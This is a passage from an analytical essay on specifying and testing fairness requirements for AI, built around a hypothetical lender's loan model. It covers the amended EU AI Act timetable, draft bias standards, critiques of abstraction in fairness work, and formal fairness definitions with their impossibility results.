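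It is hard to comply with Article 10 without using sensitive data. Privacy law generally prohibits organisations from processing information about people's ethnicity or religion, with limited exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, widened one of these exceptions. Providers of high-risk systems may process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and when synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The exception now also covers deployers and providers of other AI systems, which removes an excuse for not checking for bias but does not oblige them to check.

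### Disclosure duties under Article 50

Article 50 sets separate transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. They include telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot and marking AI-generated content. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that these duties apply from 2 August 2026 despite the delay for high-risk systems. For systems that already generated content before that date, the marking duty applies from 2 December 2026.

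Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks still had to disclose chatbots to customers from August. If the lender's agent answers applicants' questions, the line "You are talking to an AI system" at the top of the chat could meet this duty. The line is easy to specify and test, but it doesn't explain why an applicant was refused. Researchers who counted it as a transparency requirement might find a great improvement in 2026 even if no lender had started giving better reasons for refusals.

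### The amended timetable

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 in most cases. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Legislators' main reasons were delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the law.

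Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that launched its loan model in November 2027 could therefore keep using the same design without meeting the high-risk duties. This gives the lender a reason to launch early. The lender will also want to know whether retraining the model on new records counts as a significant change.

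Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that delay does not solve.

The banks' relief at the delay fits the fourth view. If they already had requirements for bias, logging and oversight, and had tested them, sixteen more months would be worth less to them. But they may have dreaded the documentation more than the work itself.

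### Why engineers still lack acceptance criteria

The Act's wording is too general to test against. Davenport's slides on the standards, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quote Article 10's requirement that data be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Suppose half of the lender's applicants are women but only 30% of its past loans went to women. The article sets no threshold for deciding whether those records are representative enough.

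Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, for standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025. By October 2026 the EU had published the reference of only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management.

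According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard covers how an organisation sets up, runs and maintains a quality management system. It can lead the lender to make someone responsible for testing and keep records of the results, but it does not set a limit on the gap in approval rates between men and women.

The standards closer to fairness and transparency are still drafts. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment in May 2026, and the draft on bias, prEN 18283, followed in October. The opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the main steps in the bias draft. A provider would first identify the groups at risk, starting from the protected characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it would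 choose and justify a fairness measure, since the competing measures cannot all be optimised together. It would then set its error tolerances before testing and record everything in a "bias profile".

An engineer at the lender would still not find a threshold in this standard. The draft describes how to arrive at an acceptance criterion, but the company chooses the number. The draft's scope also depends on what the company has written down. It includes bias that is unwanted under the provider's and deployer's own specification of the system, according to the summary by Germany's standards body, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the 2022 survey, 17% of respondents said that their projects typically did not document requirements, so they would have no such specification to start from.

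So the missing standards explain only part of the difficulty. Teams don't yet know which procedure an authority will accept, so a cautious manager has a reason to wait. But a lender can still choose a measure and a tolerance today, as the draft would require anyway.

Critics also object to leaving such choices to standards bodies. *Standardised bias?* discusses feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights as limits of standardisation. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in the standard-setting process. Speeding up that process may make objections less effective because, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the formal vote if national members support the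 draft at the comment stage. The standards bodies then deal with any comments in the next version.

### Evidence that legal duties change requirements

A legal ban on discrimination is apparently not enough to make organisations specify fairness. EU law has prohibited sex discrimination in access to services since the 2000s. Yet in the 2022 survey, whose respondents were mostly from Europe and South America, at most three in ten considered ethics and fairness critical requirements for their projects. The comparison is loose, because many respondents may have built systems that make no decisions about people.

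Napolitano gives an example of how such bans work in practice. In 2025 the Dutch human rights institute and the French equalities regulator both found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisements did not target either sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested. These findings under equality law came years after the system went into use, and only because the campaign group Global Witness had investigated the platform.

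Privacy law offers some evidence that duties can shape requirements earlier. The need for consent affected which personal attributes the data scientists in Vogelsang and Borg's study could collect and when they might have to retrain a model. Some of Cannavale and colleagues' participants also reported legal constraints on their requirements. In each case, the law affected what the team planned to build as well as what it later wrote about the system.

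Boufaied's interviews contain evidence for the opposite conclusion. Two participants, a data scientist in finance and a developer of computer vision software, recorded fairness requirements on the basis of regulations or in ethics approval documents. Yet both used either no formal fairness measure or only informal checks, and the developer said that accuracy was his team's only measure. Their organisations had addressed the second kind of neglect, missing documentation, but not the third, missing tests.

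These accounts come from a few people and cannot show how large an effect a legal duty has. The AI Act will allow a better comparison. Its high-risk category covers systems that judge the creditworthiness of individuals but not those that judge companies. Many banks have both, so a researcher could compare the requirements for the two systems in 2026 and again in 2028. If only the consumer system gained fairness requirements with thresholds and regular tests, the Act would be the most likely cause. The researcher would have to exclude systems that banks launched early to avoid the duties.

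### Real work or paperwork

The best argument that the law will lead to real work on fairness is that it makes someone responsible for it. The data science manager in Boufaied's study needed an explicit product requirement, and a legal duty is a strong reason to write one. Under the draft bias standard, the lender could not test its model first and then choose a tolerance that the model already met. It would have to show that the system was acceptable, whereas a team without such a duty can assume so until somebody complains. A provider that breaks its high-risk duties also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The lender's managers would therefore have a financial reason to care about wrongful refusals.

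The argument that it will produce paperwork starts with self-assessment. Napolitano points out that most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance, with no outside audit before release. The lender would therefore choose the measure, set the tolerance, run the test and judge the result. It could allow a gap of ten percentage points between men and women, justify this in a paragraph about commercial risk, and pass its own assessment.

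The draft standard also requires testing of data and outputs but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. The lender would have to check whether the software approved women and men equally, but it might not have to check the final decisions after loan officers had overruled some of the refusals. Those overrulings could create a gap even if the software had none.

Applicants would have little chance of noticing. Napolitano writes that they have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose, what biases it found or what it considers acceptable, because only providers and authorities see the bias profile. A wrongly refused applicant would have to challenge the decision without seeing that profile. Most people refused by a lender do not go to court, but someone did manage a challenge under privacy law, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In 2023 the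 EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

Some outsiders could still see the bias profile. Under the amended Act, national bodies that enforce equality law can request a provider's documentation through the authority that supervises AI systems, if they need it for their work. The supervising authority must grant access without undue delay and ask the provider for the documents if necessary. An equality body that received several complaints about the same lender could then compare its tolerance of ten percentage points with those of other lenders and ask why it needed such a wide tolerance.

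Paperwork of this kind would still improve many projects, because a regulator or a new developer could dispute a specific written tolerance. It would help least in teams like the one that treated 80% accuracy as proof of fairness. Such a team could fill in every part of a bias profile and still measure the wrong thing, unless someone who knew the difference between accuracy and fairness read the profile.

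## The view that ethics cannot be reduced to a quality attribute

A lender could choose a sensible measure of fairness, set a strict tolerance, pass an honest audit and still treat applicants wrongly. Supporters of the fifth view think this is likely, because they deny that fairness is a property of software in the way that response time is. Whether a refusal is fair depends partly on who set the lending policy, what the applicant can do about a mistake and who bears the consequences, none of which a test of the software covers.

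### Why shared principles are not enough

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles or similar statements for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) noted that many had converged on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. He doubted that the principles would work as well in AI development, which lacks four things that support them in medicine.

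Doctors and patients share the aim of keeping the patient healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers in private companies owe that kind of duty to shareholders. When a lender's team decides how many creditworthy applicants it can tolerate refusing, the company and the applicants want different things, and no one on the team is obliged to take the applicants' side.

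Medicine also has a long professional history in which disasters led to specific rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history, and they may never learn how their decisions affected people.

Third, medicine has proven methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases. This matters most for requirements because, Mittelstadt argues, agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements people derive from it. Nearly everyone accepts that AI should be fair. Fewer would accept that a fair lender approves men and women with similar finances equally often, since some would also want it to make up for past discrimination. Fewer still would accept a limit of two percentage points on the gap between approval rates, so the lender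 has to defend each step separately.

Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas a member expelled from a professional body for computing can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced the code and made it part of its culture.

Some of Mittelstadt's argument is dated because he wrote before the AI Act, which allows large fines for providers. But he wanted regulation to establish clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes, and the Act does not require a lender, for example, to put applicants' interests first.

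Defenders of principles claim less for them than Mittelstadt's title might suggest. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague, but proposes that internal auditors use them before release to work out how a system could fail to meet them. *From What to How* (2019) describes a large gap between principles and practice, but argues that designing AI together would be harder without a common framework. Both positions are compatible with Mittelstadt's, since he objects to relying on principles *alone*. A principle can give the lender's auditors a reason to look for unequal treatment, but they can't use it to decide whether to allow a gap of two points or ten.

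### Five errors of abstraction

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make the more radical argument that abstraction doesn't work for fairness, because fairness belongs to social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and not to the tools inside them. Computer scientists routinely use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. The paper describes five "traps", illustrated mostly with software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date if released before trial.

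The framing trap is failing to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Judges don't always follow the software, so a guarantee about its recommendations may not hold for their decisions. The lender has the same problem when loan officers overrule refusals. The online textbook chapter *Science and Technology Studies* explains that components that seem fair separately need not make a fair system. Suppose the lender uses one model to detect fraud and another to predict default, and each would pass 80 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women. If both models reject the same 20 men but each rejects a different 20 women, 80 men get loans and only 60 women do.

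Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a solution in a setting it doesn't suit. The same kind of algorithm can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work, which makes the tasks look more alike than they are. An employer who wrongly shortlists someone wastes an interview, but a lender that wrongly approves someone may leave that person with debts they can't repay. A "fair" module designed for shortlisting might therefore not account for a mistake that matters a great deal in lending.

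The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues point out that legality often depends on reasons as well as outcomes. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. They also discuss an American employment guideline under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If this applied to loans, approving 50% of women and 70% of men would fail, since 50 is about 71% of 70. But an employer that fails the threshold can still argue that its selection test is necessary for the job, and the other side can propose a less discriminatory alternative. A team that programmed only the threshold would leave out these arguments. It would also fix one definition in code, although politics and social change keep altering what people consider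 discriminatory.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change their behaviour in response to a new technology. Loan officers might stop overruling refusals because a calculated risk score looks more rigorous than their own judgement. Applicants might move debts around before applying, much as people already game credit scores. The lender might come to care less about aims the model doesn't measure, such as helping reliable customers through a bad year.

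Lastly, the solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. If the lender's records contain few self-employed women, hiring two more loan officers to assess them might work better than any model. A team that starts with the model and gradually adds social context never asks whether to build anything, so Selbst and colleagues recommend going through the traps in reverse order and asking that first.

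They recommend defining the system to include people and institutions as well as software, and accept that designers can then analyse fairness as a property of that larger system. They do not conclude that fair machine learning is impossible or that mathematics is useless.

### Questions that no threshold on the model can settle

Suppose the software keeps the gap in approval rates between groups within its limit of two percentage points, but refuses a woman a loan because her file contains her sister's debts. One refusal barely changes the approval rates. She needs someone to correct the file and reconsider the loan, and if she has lost a flat in the meantime, someone has to answer for that. A stricter limit would not help her or settle whether the lender should have automated the decision.

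Managers usually decide such matters, and they may not see them as ethical requirements. For *Implementing AI Ethics*, Agbese, Khan and Mohanani (2023) interviewed ten executives and consultants from ten Finnish software companies. The interviewees generally treated privacy and data governance as legal requirements, and the researchers found no other consideration of ethical requirements as such. One chief executive had no specific AI ethics but tried to act on general moral principles. The researchers recruited this small sample through their own contacts and referrals. Still, if managers elsewhere are similar, developers will often receive projects that someone has already decided to build without asking whether they should be built.

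### Requirements on the organisation

Requirements engineers can reply that their subject was never just the software. The *SWEBOK Guide* counts people whom a successful project may harm among the stakeholders, and Habibullah's framework allows requirements for the whole system, including the people who operate it. Nothing prevents the lender from writing requirements for itself:

| Question | Possible requirement |
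|---|---|
| Who may contest a refusal? | Any refused applicant shall be able to appeal to a loan officer who had no part in the refusal, and shall receive a written answer within 14 days. |
| Who handles the appeals? | The lender shall employ enough trained officers to answer 95% of appeals on time. |
| Who answers for harm? | A named director shall decide on compensation for wrongful refusals and have the power to suspend the software. |
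| Should the lender build it? | Development shall not begin until the board has compared the software with hiring more loan officers and published its reasons. |

An auditor could check every one of these, and none is a threshold on the model.

Real specifications can omit such requirements. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) examined a tender in which the Dutch public employment service asked suppliers for software to match jobseekers with vacancies. They analysed the six of its 17 documents that dealt with system requirements. The tender covered security and privacy in detail, including how to report a data breach. But it set no minimum quality for the recommendations and did not mention non-discrimination law. It did not make clear whether caseworkers could see why the software suggested a match. Jobseekers had no complaints procedure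 connected to the system, and the tender did not provide for training the staff who would handle complaints.

De Troya and colleagues extend the argument about abstraction to the specification, because whoever writes it decides which parts of the setting the supplier will hear about. But their findings support the requirements engineers' position too, since a sentence or two in the tender could have filled each gap. The study doesn't show that anyone was harmed, as nobody had built the system yet, and the employment service may already have had a general complaints procedure.

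### From four principles to seven requirements

The European Union has tried to turn principles into requirements on a larger scale. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes the process, which she coordinated. The final guidelines of April 2019 set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand and question what a system does. The experts derived seven requirements from these principles.

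| Requirement | Closest principle | What the lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | Let officers overrule the software |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Have a fallback if the model fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Restrict access to repayment records |
| Transparency | Explicability | Give refused applicants reasons they can follow |
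| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Compare approval rates and consult applicants |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | Study the effect of refusals on poor districts |
| Accountability | Fairness | Allow audits and compensate for mistakes |

This step adds a good deal, such as audits, redress and stakeholder involvement, much of which concerns the organisation more than the model. It also splits up the principle of fairness, because the guidelines include the ability to contest a decision under fairness, while this step puts redress under accountability. A lender that gave "fairness" to its data scientists and "accountability" to its lawyers could end up with equal approval rates and an appeals process, but nobody using the appeals to improve the model.

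The experts also argued over whether to include beneficence, the principle of doing good, and left it out of their final four principles, although the requirement on well-being covers part of it. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, compared ten reviews of AI ethics guidelines and found that responsibility, including professional responsibility, was among the seven most common principles. The experts did not include it in their seven requirements. Their guidelines therefore contain many requirements for systems and organisations but cover less of the professional duties that Mittelstadt thought AI developers lacked.

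The next step was a list of questions for developers. Smuha writes that the experts wanted to try it out on a few real uses before releasing it, but ran out of time. They published it and collected feedback from June to December 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page that was later updated, describes the final version of July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist. Developers can use the checklist in their daily work, but a lender that uses it both answers the questions and judges whether its own answers are good enough.

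In response to public comments on the draft, the experts added a section on trade-offs between principles. It says that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". The final text also explains that trustworthiness depends on the people and processes around a system as well as on its components. The experts thus accepted much of what Selbst and colleagues wanted, including the option not to build a system.

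Papademas and colleagues have since gone further towards measurement. They try to make self-assessment less subjective by representing the seven requirements and their components as a network and scoring them with PageRank and TrustRank, algorithms originally designed to rank web pages. The original TrustRank starts from pages that people have judged trustworthy, so it still relies on human judgement, but at an earlier stage.

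In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) defends more carefully the view that trustworthiness is something a system has. He describes a system by its function, its trustworthiness profile and its trustworthiness level. The profile lists what the system must do to work properly in its intended setting, including commitments on fairness and explainability. The level is a combined measure of how well the system meets those requirements. An updated system counts as the same one only if all three stay the same. This could help a regulator decide whether a retrained loan model needs a new assessment.

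But combining the commitments into one level can hide an ethical choice. Suppose the lender scores accuracy, security and fairness at 80 each and takes the average. If retraining raises accuracy to 90 and lowers fairness to 70, the average is still 80. If the lender used the lowest score instead, the level would fall to 70. Ferrario allows for different ways of calculating the level, but someone has to decide whether higher accuracy can make up for lower fairness.

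### How much of the objection survives

The reply refutes the broad claim that requirements cannot deal with ethics, because requirements can cover appeals, staff, compensation and conditions for stopping a project. It does not refute the narrower objection that specifying fairness only as a property of the model is a mistake, and that passing the test may persuade everyone that the problem is solved.

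Even when the requirements cover the whole organisation, they record decisions without justifying them. One lender could require equal approval rates and another could forbid any adjustment by sex, and both could write perfect tests for their requirements. Involving applicants in the choice would justify it better, but they may disagree with each other, and the lender would still need a way for them to reopen the question later.

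The other difficulty is that analysts lack the authority to stop a project. An analyst who joins after the board has approved the loan software can specify when the project should stop, but the board can waive that condition. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI and paying more attention to the ethics of businesses than to that of individual developers. A licensed developer would at least risk losing the licence by going along with a harmful project. Otherwise, only the board, a regulator or a court can stop it.

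The fifth view is weaker as an explanation of why teams neglect these qualities. Some ethical decisions leave no trace in requirements documents. If the lender's board rejected a proposal to judge applicants by their social media posts, a survey of requirements would miss it. But privacy is as hard to define as fairness, and Mittelstadt names both as concepts that hide deep disagreements. If being hard to define caused the neglect, teams should neglect privacy too. Yet the Dutch tender covered privacy at length and omitted discrimination, and privacy was the one ethical requirement that the Finnish managers generally recognised, because they saw it as law. Privacy law requires organisations to do specific things, such as reporting a breach, whereas a ban on discrimination leaves them to work out what to check.

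## Can fairness be written as a testable requirement?

A lender might write in its specification that "the loan system shall treat applicants fairly." Two testers could apply this requirement to the same software and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

A longer fairness requirement can still be too vague to test. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, criticise a requirement that loan applicants be "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". This wording leaves open whether fairness concerns approval rates, errors or something else, and "financial background" could cover income, employment history or address. Taken literally, the requirement would stop the lender from considering income.

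Ramadan and colleagues want a fairness requirement to specify whom it protects, which characteristics the system should not normally use to distinguish people, which attributes it may use even if a protected group suffers, and which definition of fairness applies. A tester also needs a threshold, data and a time to run the test.

### From a vague sentence to a test

The lender's team first chooses the **affected groups**, women and men. It allows the software to consider income and existing debts but not part-time work, because that is a proxy for sex.

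The team next chooses which **harm** to address. The software could refuse a woman who would have repaid, or approve one who then sinks into debt. The team decides to write its first requirement about wrongful refusals, so the **measure** is the share of reliable borrowers whom the software refuses, calculated separately for women and men.

The team sets the **threshold** at a gap of two percentage points. That number is a value judgement, but statistics determine how many cases the test needs. If the software wrongly refuses about 10% of reliable borrowers, the team needs roughly 1,700 reliable borrowers of each sex to measure the gap with a margin of error of two points. Even then, a system with a true gap of exactly two points would pass about half the time.

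Getting the data is the hardest part, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. One solution is to grant loans to a random sample of applicants, whatever the software recommends, and record who repays. This costs money, and some of these borrowers will end up with debts they cannot pay, so the loans should be small.

That leaves the **time of testing**. Repayment may take two years to observe, and by then the lender will have retrained the model. However, the team can keep the sample's applications and run every new version of the model on them, until borrowers' circumstances have changed so much that the sample is out of date. The requirement now reads:

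> Among applicants in the test sample who repaid their loans, the software shall refuse women and men at rates that differ by no more than two percentage points. The sample shall include at least 1,700 such applicants of each sex. The team shall run the test before release and after every retraining.

Engineers can find some faults before anyone trains a model. Ramadan and colleagues describe a design that sends applicants with incomes above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age, younger and older applicants will tend to face different models, and an engineer can see this in the design diagram. They also describe a bank in which one component lawfully uses nationality to assess the risk of money laundering. A second component uses that risk score to set credit limits, so nationality affects credit even though the second component never receives it.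 Ramadan and colleagues plan tools to detect such flows automatically but have not built them.

### Competing definitions

The lender's requirement uses one of several definitions of fairness. To compare them, let $Y=1$ if an applicant would default and $Y=0$ if the applicant would repay. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ if the software predicts default and therefore refuses the loan, and let $A$ be the applicant's group, $a$ or $b$.

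**Demographic parity** means that the software refuses the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

A lender can test whether it approves the same percentage of applicants from each group without knowing who would have repaid. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a decision-maker can meet this requirement by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can happen without malice if the training data include few people from one group.

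**Equalised odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, takes the outcome into account:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Reliable borrowers then face the same risk of refusal whichever group they belong to, and so do future defaulters. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for people who would repay. The lender's requirement is equal opportunity with a tolerance.

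**Equal precision**, also known as predictive parity, concerns the people the software refuses:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b)$$

If it holds, the same share of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted, so a refusal is equally well founded for both.

Equal precision differs from calibration, though the two are easily confused. Under calibration, 5% of the women and 5% of the men with an estimated 5% risk default. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that even perfectly calibrated scores generally violate equal precision once a lender applies a cut-off. For example, a lender might refuse everyone with a risk above 8%. If every refused woman has a risk of 10%, while half the refused men have a risk of 10% and the other half 30%, then 10% of the refused women would have defaulted, compared with 20% of the refused men.

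**Individual fairness** compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a system to treat similar individuals similarly, using a measure of similarity designed for the task. The lender would have to decide whether a nurse with irregular shifts is similar to an office worker on the same income. Ramadan and colleagues use a narrower version: two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic must get the same decision. This is easy to test by changing the entry for sex and running the software again. But a model that never receives that entry passes automatically, even if it penalises part-time work.

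**Counterfactual fairness** deals with such proxies. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require the prediction for a person to be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to a different group. Imagining a woman as a man also means changing whatever her sex caused, such as years of part-time work. To run the test, the lender needs a causal model of how sex affects employment and income, and experts may disagree about that model.

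Hardt's and Kusner's definitions of fairness conflict even when prediction is perfect. A system that predicts every default correctly always satisfies equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues consider an advantage of their definition. For Kusner and colleagues, the same system can be unfair. If prejudiced employers reject qualified members of one group, and some of those rejected default because they have no job, a correct prediction carries the employers' discrimination into the lending decision. The two definitions differ on whether actual default is a fair basis for refusing a loan, and testing the software cannot settle that.

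### A worked example

The group measures can also conflict with each other. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply, and 50% of the first group and 20% of the second would default. Most lenders would see far lower rates, but these keep the arithmetic simple. In both groups, the software has 80% precision, meaning that four in five refused applicants would have defaulted, and 80% recall, meaning that it refuses four in five of those who would default.

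| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Refused and would default | 400 | 160 |
| Refused and would repay | 100 | 40 |
| Reliable borrowers wrongly refused | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be refused as one in the second, although the software is equally precise for both groups and finds the same share of defaulters in each.

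The result follows from an identity in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let $p$ be a group's default rate, $v$ the precision and $r$ the recall. In a group of $N$ applicants there are $pN$ future defaulters, of whom the software refuses $rpN$. These make up a fraction $v$ of all refusals, so the number of wrongful refusals is $rpN(1-v)/v$. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ reliable borrowers gives the false positive rate, which here is the rate of wrongful refusal:

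$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot r$$

This is $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$ for the first group and $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.05$ for the second. Only the first factor differs, and it depends entirely on the default rate.

The lender has several ways to close the gap:

- It could refuse 120 more reliable borrowers in the second group. Both groups would then have a wrongful refusal rate of 20%, but precision in the second group would fall to 50%, and nobody in the first group would be better off.
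- It could refuse only 125 people in the first group, 100 future defaulters and 25 reliable borrowers. This lowers the rate there to 5% and keeps precision at 80%, but 400 defaulters would get loans.
- It could collect better information about the first group and cut wrongful refusals there from 100 to 25 while still refusing 400 defaulters. This helps reliable borrowers without increasing defaults, but precision in the first group rises to 94%, so equal precision no longer holds.

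### When the measures cannot all be satisfied

The identity implies that if two groups have different default rates and the software has the same precision for both, it cannot also have both equal recall and equal rates of wrongful refusal. The exceptions are a system that never refuses a reliable borrower and a useless one that never refuses a defaulter.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. In lending terms, its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for reliable borrowers in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal default rates. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so the lender cannot avoid it by going back to loan officers.

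Both results began with a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that COMPAS had equal precision for both groups. They could both be right about the numbers because they were testing different requirements. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. With those rates, equal precision and equal recall would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also identified a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

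However, the impossibility matters less in practice if a requirement includes a tolerance. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximate fairness on all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal default rates, but a lender's default rates may be close enough. If precision and recall are 80% for both groups and one group has a default rate of 20%, the other group's rate can rise to almost 26% before the gap in wrongful refusals exceeds two percentage points. A team should therefore compare default rates before concluding that it must give up one of the measures.

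Some fairness definitions can be met together even when the groups have very different default rates. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examined seven common definitions for yes-or-no decisions and found 12 combinations to which none of the others can be added: seven pairs and five sets of three. A lender could require two or three of the seven at once, but not four, unless the groups have equal default rates. Some combinations would severely limit how well the software performs for one of the groups.

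The lender can test only two of those seven definitions from its ordinary records, demographic parity and false omission rate parity. The second is met when the same share of approved applicants in each group defaults. The other five definitions depend on whether refused applicants would have defaulted.

### Choosing a definition and recording why

Automated tools can run these tests, but none of those Ramadan and colleagues reviewed offers guidance on when to use which definition of fairness. They describe two of the older tools, FairTest, which needs a dataset of possible inputs, and Themis, which generates inputs from a description of valid ones.

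The choice depends on whose interests count most. A refused applicant who would have repaid has reason to prefer equal rates of wrongful refusal. A manager may prefer equal precision, so that loan officers can give every refusal the same weight. Someone who thinks past discrimination caused the difference in default rates may want demographic parity. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

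Boufaied recommends that teams agree on a definition early and suggests including people such as developers, policymakers, AI experts and lawyers. That list omits applicants, who are harmed by wrongful refusals. Agreement may also take time because practitioners often disagree about which notions of fairness apply and how to weigh them against accuracy or efficiency, according to *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*.

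The lender should therefore record its choice as a decision, with reasons. For example, the team might write that it chose equal rates of wrongful refusal because errors harm reliable applicants most, and that it rejected equal precision because the groups' default rates differed too much for the system to meet both criteria. The lender should also record who took part, any objections and a date for review.

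The requirement should include the formula, because the names of fairness measures are used inconsistently. Boufaied first treats "statistical parity" as another name for demographic parity, then describes the two as conflicting measures. Hardt and colleagues treat repayment as the positive outcome, so their "true positive rate" is the share of reliable borrowers who get loans. In the worked example, a positive prediction means default, so the same term would mean the share of defaulters refused, and a tester who knew only the term could check the wrong people.

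### How seldom practitioners' texts define fairness formally

If practitioners routinely made this choice, the material they publish should contain formal definitions. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (December 2025) examined blogs, reports and technical articles that had not been peer reviewed. The researchers ran four web searches in July 2025, looked at the first 100 results of each, and extracted 686 relevant passages from the 65 articles they kept.

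Of these, 78 passages defined fairness:

| Type of definition | Passages |
|---|---|
| Non-discrimination or equal treatment | 18 |
| Dependent on context, ethics or norms | 18 |
| Linked to sensitive attributes, such as sex or age | 13 |
| Formal, causal or model-based | 9 |
| Statistical, such as equal rates across groups | 8 |
| Other types | 12 |

Only 17 of the 78 passages (22%) belonged to the two formal categories, and those 17 came from ten of the 65 articles. The rest mostly resembled the sentence the lender started with.

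Another 202 passages described how teams manage fairness during development. The largest group, with 55 passages, covered training the model and reducing its bias. Only 14 covered requirements and policy, and nine covered fairness testing. There was little overlap between passages that defined fairness and passages about managing it. Teams that follow the advice in these passages would often try to reduce bias without first deciding how much is acceptable.

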